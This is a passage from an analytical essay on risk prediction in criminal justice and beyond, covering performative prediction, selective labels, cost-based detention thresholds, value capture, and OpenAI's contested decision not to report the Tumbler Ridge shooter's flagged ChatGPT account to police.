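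The evidence that detention leads to more convictions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads to more crime. Convictions alone may be enough to raise a person's risk score. If the New Jersey suspect pleads guilty in exchange for a jail sentence of at least two weeks, that sentence adds 2 points to his next PSA total, whether or not jail has changed his behaviour.

Contact with the justice system may also change the attitudes and friendships that other tools use to predict crime. *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, describes Seth Prins's study of 500 Pittsburgh boys followed from age 7 to 28. After each arrest or conviction, the boys reported more antisocial attitudes and behaviour, and more friends who broke the law. Risk assessments often treat these as causes of crime. Prins controlled for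 family, school and neighbourhood, and in some models for each boy's stable traits. Still, a boy's life might already have been getting worse in ways that led to both the arrest and the new friends. If Prins is right, a tool that uses attitudes and friendships is partly measuring the effects of earlier arrests.

### When a warning works

Suppose a probation office flags 1,000 people, 400 of whom would offend without help. It puts them all on a support programme, and as a result only 200 offend. The tool's positive predictive value falls from 40 to 20 percent, and its false positives rise from 600 to 800. The office has kept 200 people from offending, but an auditor who looked only at the records would conclude that the tool had got worse.

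Retraining could then undo the gain. The new model would give people like these a risk of 20 percent. If the threshold for support were 30 percent, the office would stop helping them, and the next 1,000 would again commit 400 offences. After another retraining, the office would flag such people again.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates the problem with hospitals that predict which patients will soon need to return. A high score leads to follow-up care, and if the care works, the patient stays at home and the warning looks false. The paper contrasts this with models that predict death. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of a high score, the patient's death will seem to confirm the prediction. Neither hospital can judge its model from outcomes alone. It would need to know what happens to similar patients who don't get the same response, which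 requires estimating the effect of intervening.

### People with no outcome

When a judge jails someone until trial, nobody finds out whether he would have come to court or committed a crime if released. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because the data contain outcomes only for people who were released. Liu and colleagues point out that money can affect who is released. Where courts still use cash bail, the data may lack outcomes for many defendants who stayed in jail because they couldn't pay.

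Suppose 1,000 defendants have the same score. Judges release 600 of them, and 120 of those released (20 percent) are arrested again. No one can observe whether the other 400 would have been arrested if released, so the true rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 12 percent, if none of them would have been, to 52 percent, if all of them would have been. A developer who trains only on the released defendants gets 20 percent, which is right for the group only if the judges' choices had nothing to do with risk. A developer who carelessly records the jailed defendants as having "no new arrest" gets 12 percent.

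Judges often know things that the data leave out, such as how a defendant behaved in court. If they used that knowledge well, the 400 defendants they detained were riskier than the 600 they released, and the tool will underestimate the risk of releasing everyone with that score. If the judges were wrong or prejudiced, the tool could overestimate that risk. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring this information produces inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

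Differences in leniency between judges can help when outcomes are missing for people who were jailed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and their colleagues used bail cases that courts had assigned to judges more or less at random. They started with the people a lenient judge had released, whose outcomes were in the data, and had an algorithm pick the riskiest for jail until its release rate matched a strict judge's. The algorithm did better than some judges at reducing reoffending. But the method provides no information about people whom even the lenient judge would jail.

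Even a lenient judge cannot release some defendants, because the law rules out bail for them. The usual correction for missing outcomes gives extra weight to released people who resemble those in jail, so it fails if nobody like them is ever released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes that when judges consistently jail a certain kind of defendant, the developer should assume that such defendants would have offended. This might be reasonable where judges are usually right, but any mistake the judges share would also enter the training data.

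*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when judges see information that is missing from the data, researchers can establish only a range for how well an algorithm would perform. To get a single figure, they have to assume that people with the same recorded facts would have similar outcomes whether or not the judge released them, and that every type of defendant has some chance of release.

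### Accurate predictions and good outcomes

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. They call such predictions performative. In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed population. If predictions are performative, each model produces its own population, and the developer should measure each model's error on the population it produces. They call this the performative risk:

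PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the population that results when the deployer acts on that model, Z is a person's features and outcome, and ℓ measures the error. The difficulty is that changing θ changes both the predictions and the population.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the population it produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. These can be different models, as the following example, adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, shows. Suppose 60 percent of a group of defendants would be arrested again if nobody scored them. Judges treat them more harshly the further their score is above 50, and this harsher treatment raises the true rearrest rate by a quarter of a percentage point for each point above 50.

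| Model | Predicted rate | Actual rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on records from before scoring | 60% | 62.5% | 0.235 |
| Retrained once | 62.5% | 63.1% | 0.233 |
| Stable | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.232 |
| Optimal | 70% | 65% | 0.230 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated, so an auditor would find nothing wrong with it, even though more of these defendants are arrested again than if the court had never used a score. The optimal model is worse for them. It exaggerates their risk, which makes arrests more common and therefore easier to predict, and this reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. "Optimal" here means only that the model has the lowest error, regardless of how many arrests result.

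Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the population doesn't react too strongly to changes in the model and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. If the conditions fail, retraining may never reach a stable model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining leads to the model with the highest performative risk. Developers therefore can't assume a tool is good just because it no longer changes when retrained.

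Now suppose the court responds to high scores with effective help, so that each point above 50 lowers the true rate by a quarter of a point. The stable model then predicts 58 percent, and 58 percent of defendants have a new arrest. Both stable models are perfectly calibrated, but the mean squared error is 0.244 instead of 0.232, because outcomes are harder to predict when the rate is closer to 50 percent. A court that chose between the two policies by predictive accuracy would choose harsher treatment, which leads to about five more arrests for every 100 defendants.

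## Whose losses does the decision threshold count?

A judge who knows that a defendant has a 30 percent chance of committing a violent crime still has to decide whether 30 percent is enough to jail him. The answer depends on how bad the crime would be, how bad jail is and whose suffering the judge counts. Whoever sets a threshold makes these judgments in advance for every defendant, often without writing down the reasons.

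### How costs become a threshold

Suppose a court treats jail as a loss only if the defendant would have done nothing wrong. Let C1 be the cost of jailing a harmless person (a false positive) and C2 the cost of releasing someone who then attacks a victim (a false negative). If p is the chance that this defendant will attack someone, jailing him has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C1 and releasing him has an expected loss of p × C2. Jail has the smaller expected loss when

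p > C1/(C1 + C2)

If a month of wrongful detention counts as a loss of 20 units and a violent crime as a loss of 80, the threshold is 20/(20 + 80), or 20 percent. Among defendants exactly at that threshold, the court jails four people who would not have committed a violent crime for every one who would have.

But jail also harms people who would have attacked someone. Suppose detention has a cost D for everyone the court detains, and completely prevents a harm H. Releasing the defendant has an expected loss of p × H, and jailing him costs D whatever he would have done. The court should then jail him only when

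p > D/H

With the same numbers, the threshold is 20/80, or 25 percent. The two rules agree if the court uses the net harm of a false negative for C2. Releasing a future attacker causes a harm of H but spares him D, so C2 should be H − D, and C1/(C1 + C2) then equals D/H. A court that sets C2 to H is giving no weight, perhaps without noticing, to a future attacker's time in jail.

The table below keeps the harm of the crime at 80 and varies the cost that the court assigns to a month in jail.

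| Cost of a month in jail | Threshold if only wrongful detention counts | Threshold if every detention counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 20% | 25% |
| 60 | 43% | 75% |
| 80 | 50% | 100% |
| 160 | 67% | Never detain |

If a court ignored the defendant's losses and counted only the price of a jail bed, at 1 unit, its threshold would be about 1 percent under either rule. The rules differ most when jail is very harmful. If a month in jail is twice as bad as the crime, jailing even someone who is certain to attack does more harm than good, but a court that counts only wrongful detentions would still jail anyone with a risk above 67 percent.

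The tool's scores and accuracy are the same in every row. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) argue more generally in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* that choosing an objective requires value judgements, and that an optimised decision can still serve narrow interests.

Both rules also assume that detention prevents all the harm a defendant would otherwise do. If it prevents only half, the D/H threshold doubles. In the research that compared strict and lenient bail judges, detention had no net effect on future crime. If that is right, detaining the defendants on whom judges disagree doesn't benefit potential victims on average, and a court can't justify it by the crime it prevents.

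### Trading days in jail against crimes

To apply these rules, a court has to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, asked people to make that comparison for themselves. US constitutional law allows detention before trial when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the defendant's interest in liberty. Stevenson and Mayson read this as requiring detention to prevent more harm than it inflicts. Because the law also forbids punishing people before trial, they argue that a court must give full weight to the harm the detained person suffers, as in the D/H rule.

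Stevenson, an economist and law professor, describes the survey in UVA Law's podcast *Common Law S4 Ep 7*. Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being a crime victim. They then chose between, for example, a month in jail and being the victim of a burglary. If someone chose jail, the next question raised the term to a year. After a few such choices, respondents said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. Stevenson and Mayson asked respondents about themselves because they expected people to assume that a stranger facing jail had probably done something bad, and so to care less about him.

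The median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as a serious assault. Answers were much the same across race, gender and class, and among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime. If the harm of jail grows in proportion to its length, a month's detention has to prevent 30 burglaries, ten robberies or one serious assault to be worthwhile.

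No risk tool comes close to identifying people that dangerous. Stevenson and Mayson cite a study of COMPAS in which even the highest-risk group had only a 2.5 percent chance of an arrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of these people for a month to prevent one such offence. By the median respondent's estimate, jailing them would do as much harm as 40 serious assaults. Yet US jails hold almost 500,000 people awaiting trial on any given day, although many are there because they can't afford bail.

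The 2.5 percent figure understates the risk of violence, because most violent crimes never lead to an arrest. If one in five does, as reporting and arrest rates roughly imply, the true risk is nearer 12 percent, still far below the 100 percent threshold that the median answer implies for a month in jail. But someone who thinks a serious assault is as bad as a year in jail would set the threshold for a month's detention at about 8 percent, and the highest-risk group would exceed it if the violence was serious. The conclusion is therefore strong for the median respondent but weaker for people who fear violence much more than jail.

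The survey also didn't cover murder, and days in jail are hard to compare with being killed. A person who thought death was as bad as 40 years in jail would accept a month's detention to prevent a 0.2 percent risk of murder. Rare but terrible crimes can justify much lower thresholds than burglary or robbery, if anyone can identify the people likely to commit them.

Stevenson and Mayson take seriously the objection that an arrested person may be partly to blame for the risk he poses. They admit that it can seem unjust to give his losses the same weight as those of someone he is credibly accused of threatening. Giving his losses half weight would halve the D/H threshold. They suspect that courts already discount detainees' losses without admitting it, partly because so many detainees are poor, Black or brown. Bambauer and Roth (2021) found a similar dislike of jail in a related survey on punishment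 after conviction, and their first results suggest that the usual sentences for some crimes are grossly out of proportion to the harm done.

### Why officials may fear one error more

Officials also have their own losses to consider. A judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime may face hostile news coverage and, in extreme cases, lose the job. Stevenson says in the UVA Law podcast that judges talk about being very sensitive to this. A needless detention seldom has such consequences for the judge, because nobody can identify it afterwards. A judge who privately counts a bad release as 100 times worse than a needless detention has a threshold of about 1 percent under the C1/(C1 + C2) rule.

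The explanation is plausible, but Stevenson's account of what judges tell her is weak evidence for it. High rates of detention don't prove it, since unaffordable bail and poor predictions also keep low-risk people in jail. The New York parole study, which concluded that the board was holding many low-risk prisoners, is similarly ambiguous. A better test would be whether judges detain more people after local news covers a crime by someone on release, even though the defendants are no more dangerous than before.

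Some pressures work in the other direction. Jails fill up and cost money, so a county may prefer to release people. Companies that screen chatbot conversations may also have reasons to avoid acting, as the lawsuits against OpenAI allege.

### The account that OpenAI closed

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, for "gun violence activity and planning". The phrase comes from a lawsuit that Bond (2026) describes in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. Staff debated whether to alert the police, but the company decided not to. OpenAI closed the account, but Van Rootselaar opened a second one, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

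On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and a member of staff at her former school before killing herself. Around two dozen other people were injured.

Fortune (2026) reported that the parents of a critically wounded girl sued in British Columbia in March, alleging that OpenAI had known about plans for a mass attack. The families of seven victims sued in California in April, and 30 people who had been at the school did so on 2 September. They accuse OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of failing to warn the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The September complaints allege that the investigators were overruled by Chris Lehane's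 global affairs team, which handles public relations.

OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision, and said that neither politics nor public relations was a factor. The investigators report to Kwon, not to Lehane. The courts have not yet decided who made the decision or why.

British Columbia's government filed its own suit on 21 September. It wants OpenAI to cover costs that include rebuilding the school, and it wants a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

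Altman has apologised for not alerting the police, but OpenAI maintains that the account didn't meet its threshold. Futurism reports that the company's leaders, unlike its safety staff, saw no imminent threat in the chats, and that OpenAI also cited users' privacy. In September the company asked the US court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 7 December it argued that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. OpenAI says its position differs from that of a psychotherapist, who may have such a duty when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person.

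According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures support OpenAI's claim that the chatbot resisted her. But if many of the refusals concerned violence, the figures also suggest that OpenAI's systems had many warning signs available.

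Outsiders may soon be able to judge how clear the warning was. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a US judge has ordered the release of conversations the defendants wanted to seal. According to Bot Mutiny, the order covers court filings that discuss the chats, and the parties are still arguing over the complete logs.

### What counts as "imminent and credible"

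OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how a conversation can reach the police. Automated systems flag it, and trained staff read it in context and look at the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case to investigators, who assess the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

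The criteria are flexible because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. This lets reviewers consider more kinds of evidence, but the criteria don't specify how likely an attack has to be. One reviewer might call a risk credible at one in ten, and another at one in a thousand. Without a stated probability, or published examples of cases on either side of the threshold, users can't tell what would lead to a report.

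The word "imminent" causes a separate problem. The shooting happened eight months after OpenAI flagged the account, so even if reviewers had known in June that an attack would happen in February, they could have truthfully said it was not imminent. Requiring imminence limits reports to the short periods in which prediction works best, but it also rules out some early warnings that police would have had time to investigate. OpenAI's leaders and safety staff could have agreed about the danger and still disagreed about whether it met the standard.

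In an earlier description of the policy, in Gizmodo, a human reviewer also had to find an imminent threat before the company could contact the police. In the April version, OpenAI says it does notify the police, and it adds the flexible criteria. This sounds like a lower threshold, but it is hard to tell whether OpenAI now reports more people, because it has published a total for only one quarter.

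### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from, which countries were involved or how many led to arrests. If half of the reported users were planning attacks, OpenAI helped police find about 100 dangerous people. If one in a hundred was, it helped them find two and reported about 198 people who were not planning anything. The published figure is consistent with both, and it doesn't include the dangerous users OpenAI decided not to report.

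OpenAI supported its claim about disrupting plots with links to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused the farmer of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody. Since his release on 13 August, he has had to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the conversation with ChatGPT.

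The referral either saved a child's life or put a man in jail for things he would never have done. The arrest doesn't show which, because no one can observe what he would have done if he had stayed free. The same is true of defendants detained before trial. ChatGPT's replies could also matter, since his words might read differently if the chatbot had been helping him write a story. If he served the 54 days without a break, his detention began around 20 June, so the case can't be one of the third quarter's referrals.

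OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026, and 126,597 reports from the company to a US clearing house for child exploitation cases. The page doesn't give the number of people OpenAI reported to the police over possible violence. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027. Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't said which measures the report will include.

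### Should the company report more people?

Those who want more reporting to police can point to June 2025, when OpenAI considered the user dangerous enough to ban. The ban didn't warn anyone in Tumbler Ridge, and OpenAI lost track of her when she opened another account. Police can check things that a chatbot company can't, such as whether someone has guns or has threatened people before. They may already have one worrying report and need a second to see the pattern. Potential victims have no say in the company's decision and can't protect themselves from a threat they don't know about.

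A referral can also be much less harmful than jail, which justifies a lower threshold. Suppose an attack would kill eight people, each death is as bad as 40 years in jail, and a police inquiry is as bad for the user as a week in jail. If the inquiry would certainly prevent the attack, the D/H rule supports reporting any risk above about 1 in 17,000. If only one inquiry in ten would prevent it, the threshold is about 1 in 1,700. These values are invented, but a company would have to give deaths very little weight, or treat police inquiries as very harmful, for a 1 percent risk to be too low to report.

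Those who want less reporting worry about the many people who write about violence but will never commit any. OpenAI acknowledges that users discuss violence in fiction, history and politics, and when they are afraid or angry. Because attacks are rare, most of the people whom even careful reviewers report may be harmless. Users who expect a police visit may stop telling the chatbot about violent thoughts, including users it could have persuaded to get help. More reports also leave police less time for each one, so beyond some point extra reports could make an attack more likely to succeed.

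OpenAI also can't control what the police do with a report. If a report leads to 54 days in jail instead of an inquiry as bad as a week in jail, the threshold in the example rises from 1 in 17,000 to about 1 in 2,200. If the report also has a one-in-ten chance of preventing the attack, the threshold is about 1 in 220. A police visit to someone in a mental health crisis can end badly, and some governments might use a report as an excuse to arrest a critic. A threshold that is reasonable where officers start with a conversation may be far too low if the police start with an arrest instead.

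Both arguments are strong, and the disagreement is partly about facts. If OpenAI published what happened to the people it reported, and how many of them had weapons or a plan, outsiders could judge whether its threshold was too high or too low. They would still disagree about how to weigh an innocent person's weeks in jail against a small chance of preventing several deaths.

### How lawsuits could move the threshold

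The company, the user and potential victims bear very different losses from a mistake.

| | OpenAI reports a harmless user | OpenAI doesn't report a future attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Potential victims | Little direct loss, but police have less time for other threats | Injury or death |
| User | Loss of privacy, questioning and perhaps jail | Prison or death after the attack |
| Company | Staff time and perhaps some users' trust | Bad publicity, lawsuits and possible damages |

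If a company considers only its own losses, its threshold depends mostly on what courts and the public make it pay. Suppose each referral costs it $5,000 in staff time and lost trust, and failing to report an attacker costs it $1 million in bad publicity. Its threshold is then 0.5 percent. If courts also made it pay damages, raising the cost of a missed attacker to $100 million, the threshold would fall to 0.005 percent, or 1 in 20,000. Neither calculation includes the user's losses.

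Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks companies shouldn't make this choice. He told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems also profit from them, and he contrasted self-regulation with a legal requirement to report violent threats. This is a good reason to want some outside pressure, because without it a company can save itself trouble by leaving potential victims at risk.

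But liability for failing to report could push the threshold too low. A company could protect itself by reporting anyone who might later embarrass it, even if the police could do nothing useful with the report. A jury would also hear from the injured and bereaved, but not from the harmless people whom the company would have reported under a lower threshold. If reported users could sue over careless referrals, and this cost the company an average of $45,000 per referral, its threshold in the example would rise from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000.

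Liability could also discourage companies from looking for threats. Much of the case against OpenAI rests on what its systems and staff noticed in June 2025, and a company that scanned fewer conversations would notice less that could be used against it. Courts or legislators could prevent this by requiring companies to monitor for threats, but companies would then have to read more of their users' private conversations.

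If OpenAI wins its argument that it had no duty to warn, it will remain free to choose its own threshold for reporting users. Its current policy already goes further than the psychotherapist's duty OpenAI describes, because it allows the company to report a user who hasn't named a target. OpenAI could keep reporting such users or stop, without having to justify the decision to potential victims or users.

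## Can a risk score replace the goals of the people who use it?

A judge who decides whether to jail a defendant before trial has to weigh the risk he poses against his liberty, his job and his chance to prepare a defence. The Public Safety Assessment scores only the risk. After a few years of using it, she may come to think of a good decision as one that keeps risk down, without ever having decided that liberty matters less.

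The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) gives a general account of this kind of change in *Value Capture*. First, a person or institution has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, their surroundings present a simplified version of some value, usually as a number. Third, that version, unmodified, comes to dominate how they reason and decide in that area.

Nguyen uses his own career as an example in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*. He went into philosophy because he loved strange questions about the meaning of life. In graduate school he learned that his profession ranks journals and departments, and he became so keen to move up the rankings that he wrote philosophy that bored him.

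Relying on a number isn't by itself capture. If someone buys a step counter to get healthier and asks after a few months whether she feels better, she is still pursuing health. Allegheny County's developers treated their proxies this way when they checked the repeat-report model and then dropped it.

People may not notice that their values have changed. Nguyen uses the term "application capture" for when people describe their values as they always have but use a number to decide whether they are living up to them. A judge could sincerely say that she balances safety against liberty and still detain nearly everyone with a score of 6.

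### Why clear numbers win

Part of the explanation is psychological. People tend to believe what is easy to take in, even when something irrelevant, such as a legible font, makes it easy. Numbers are familiar and easy to compare. Nguyen also thinks that people enjoy clear goals for their own sake. Players of a game know exactly what they are aiming at and how well they are doing, and a metric brings some of that relief into ordinary work.

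Risk scores are also easier to defend in public. A judge who releases a man with a score of 2 can point to the score if the police arrest him again. If she releases a man with a score of 5 because his employer vouched for him in court, she has to justify her impression to people who weren't there.

Large institutions also prefer numbers because they need measures that work in many places. Nguyen borrows an example about English land measures from the historian Theodore Porter. A hide was the amount of land that would support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could work out its size. Acreage is a worse guide to what land can produce, but a distant official can use it without knowing the place. Nguyen concludes that finding a better metric won't solve the problem, because any metric that works across a large institution has to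 leave out local detail. The PSA counts a missed court date the same way whether the defendant fled or missed a bus, which is partly why courts in different states can use it.

Letting local people choose the metric helps only partly. Nguyen and his colleagues campaigned to protect the humanities at their university. He wanted more creative new staff, but the group settled on raising the number of posts by 5 percent and the representation of people of colour by 20 percent, because it could track those figures for years. He uses the term "value swamping" for when people help set a shared target and the target then takes over their own reasoning. APPR advises that local communities draw up the PSA's grid. This would give them more say, but they would still have to express their priorities as squares on a grid.

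### The harm, and the case for shared numbers

Nguyen considers three possible harms. People may lose control over their own values, although he is undecided about how to argue this. Explicit rules may fail to express everything people care about. The third harm, the only one he argues for at length, is that standardised values fit particular people badly. When he took up rock climbing, he was miserable trying to advance through the difficulty grades, but happy once he tried to climb as elegantly as he could. Someone who accepts the grades as the whole point of climbing, even freely, never discovers that a different goal would suit them better.

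The argument has to be adapted for courts. Judges don't hold their values for the sake of their own happiness, and a defendant's result shouldn't depend on his judge's personality. The loss falls on the defendant rather than the judge. A judge who learns that people she jailed for a week lost their homes would normally give liberty more weight next time, but she won't learn from those cases if she looks only at risk.

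Defenders of metrics can reply that judgement without them is often worse. A judge's values may include prejudice or a fear of bad press. Shared numbers let outsiders compare officials and hold them to account. Laqueur and Copus, for example, needed risk estimates to argue that New York's parole board was holding many low-risk prisoners. Defendants can also point to someone with the same score whom a court treated more leniently.

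Nguyen accepts much of this. He thinks shared targets are worth their drawbacks for cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates, and he proposes "value federalism", in which people set some values for a whole society and others locally or for themselves. Equal treatment is one of a court's own values, so courts have good reason to use common standards. The reply therefore answers the complaint that scores are standardised better than the complaint that they are narrow. A court that publishes only its rearrest rate is accountable only for rearrests. If it also published the number of days people spent in jail before trial, officials would have another number to weigh against risk.

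People may also chase a metric without caring about it. After a magazine began ranking US law schools, many schools gave up distinctive missions, such as serving poor communities nearby, because schools that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants. Nguyen treats this as a case of perverse incentives, since administrators could have kept their old values while giving in to the pressure. He thinks many students, however, were captured, because they came to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake. A judge who follows a risk score because she fears blame is like the administrators, and protecting her from blame might be enough to change her decisions.

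### Three failures that look alike

Suppose a court jails the New Jersey burglary suspect although he is unlikely to hurt anyone. There are at least three possible explanations.

The court may have wanted to detain violent people but adopted a tool that predicts any arrest. This is misspecification, because the court stated its own goal badly. Another possibility is value capture, in which the court's goal narrows to what the score measures. Its judges may once have asked about a defendant's work and family, and now ask only about his score. The court may also have a conflict of interest with the suspect, if it knowingly decides that making the town slightly safer justifies a month in jail and the suspect who has to spend that month there disagrees.

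| Failure | Evidence that would identify it | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | Documents from before the tool's adoption describe a goal that the target doesn't measure, and officials object to the results once they understand them | A better target |
| Value capture | Officials weighed other aims before they had the score and stopped afterwards, and they keep following it without any reward or penalty for doing so | Regular review of the score against the original goal |
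| Conflict of interest | Officials understand and approve of results that harm the scored people | Legal limits, or a say for the scored people |

The failures can occur together, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A more accurate tool wouldn't settle a conflict of interest, and it could encourage capture by giving judges more reason to trust its score.

Value capture is the hardest of the three to prove. Researchers need to know how officials decided before they had a score, and a change in their decisions isn't enough to prove it. If a judge sees a high score and detains a man she would otherwise have released, she may have learned that he is more dangerous than he looked, while still valuing liberty as much as before.

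### Does seeing a score change what people care about?

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) designed an experiment to separate these two effects. They recruited 2,140 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks. Of these, 1,040 considered whether to detain defendants before trial, and 1,100 considered government loans for home improvements, where avoiding defaults competes with helping people on low incomes. About half of each group saw a risk score, but no recommendation.

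About three quarters of the participants made decisions, and the rest estimated the risk of each defendant or applicant. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each person as the risk that the decision-makers perceived. They didn't ask anyone to do both, because asking about risk would have drawn attention to it. If a score only informs people, groups that perceive the same risk should make the same decisions whether or not they saw the score.

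| | No score shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants: increase in odds of detention per 10 points of perceived risk | 1.82 times | 2.39 times |
| Defendants: detained | 44.5% | 42.1% |
| Loans: average perceived risk | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Loans: chance of rejection at a perceived risk of 30% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| Loans: rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |

In Green and Chen's study, participants who saw a risk score were 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain a defendant whose perceived risk was 30 percent, and 8.7 points more likely to detain one at 60 percent. A rise in perceived risk from 30 to 60 percent multiplied the odds of detention by nearly 14 with the score, compared with about 6 without it. Detention fell overall, but in the simulations, the change in how participants weighed risk reduced detention more for white defendants than for Black defendants, widening the gap between the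 two groups from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

In the loans task, the score made applicants look much safer, but participants rejected about as many as before. Green and Chen estimate that rejections would have fallen to about 15 percent if participants had weighed risk the same way as people who saw no score.

The participants didn't seem to notice this. Those who had seen a score expressed slightly less support for basing decisions on risk, even though they had become more responsive to it. This resembles application capture, in which stated values stay the same while decisions change.

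Some of the results have other possible explanations. People who see the same score probably agree more closely about each defendant's risk. Their decisions would then follow the average estimate more closely, even if nobody gave risk more weight. In the loans task, participants may have rejected roughly the riskiest fifth of applicants, however high or low their estimates were. Rejections would then stay level when every estimate fell, which would look like greater caution in the analysis. Green and Chen report that their data rule out a related explanation, that the score only made people more confident in their estimates.

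The experiment is good evidence that a score can change decisions by more than the information it adds, but it is weak evidence of value capture. The participants were not judges, spent about 19 minutes on the task, and had no settled way of balancing these aims for a score to displace. Green and Chen also cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a well-off one, but the study couldn't show whether their values had changed or only their estimates of risk.

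Officials don't always defer to risk scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. In one trial of the PSA, a judge went against its recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of cases, according to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Neither finding rules out the score replacing officials' own goals in the cases where they follow it, but both suggest that this is far from automatic.

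### Chicago's list of likely victims

In 2013 the Chicago Police Department began a pilot programme to reduce gun violence. With the Illinois Institute of Technology, it produced a Strategic Subjects List of people at high risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. A Verge report reproduced in the AI Incident Database describes a plan to offer these people services such as counselling. It also quotes Christopher Mallette, who ran a local violence-reduction group, as wanting to show them "the carrot and the stick", with jail for anyone who stayed out of line.

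The first version of the list predicted only who would be murdered. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, explain that it used two facts about a person. One was how many people who had been arrested alongside him later became homicide victims. The other was the number of such victims one step further away, who had been arrested with someone he had been arrested with. Police reviewed the results and put 426 people on the list. By 2017 the city was scoring people on their chance of either pulling the trigger or getting shot, as Posadas (2017) describes in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*

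Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation RAND evaluated the first version of the list. Police headquarters had sent it to commanders in 22 districts with almost no guidance on what to do. Most commanders told officers to contact the people on it, either by visiting them or by approaching them when they ran into them. Only one district's commander visited people or their families with someone from a nonprofit that coordinated services.

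The researchers compared people on the list with high-scoring people who were not on it, weighting the comparison group to resemble the listed people in age, arrest record and links to homicide victims. Over the next year, listed people were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but that estimate is based on nine arrests among listed people and five in the comparison group, so a few more or fewer arrests could change it a great deal.

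More frequent contact with the police didn't explain the extra arrests. The list was meant to identify people in danger, but the department told the researchers that officers searched it for possible suspects after a shooting. Around the time the study came out, ABC7 Chicago quoted the police superintendent, Eddie Johnson, as warning people on the list that "their violent behavior will not be tolerated".

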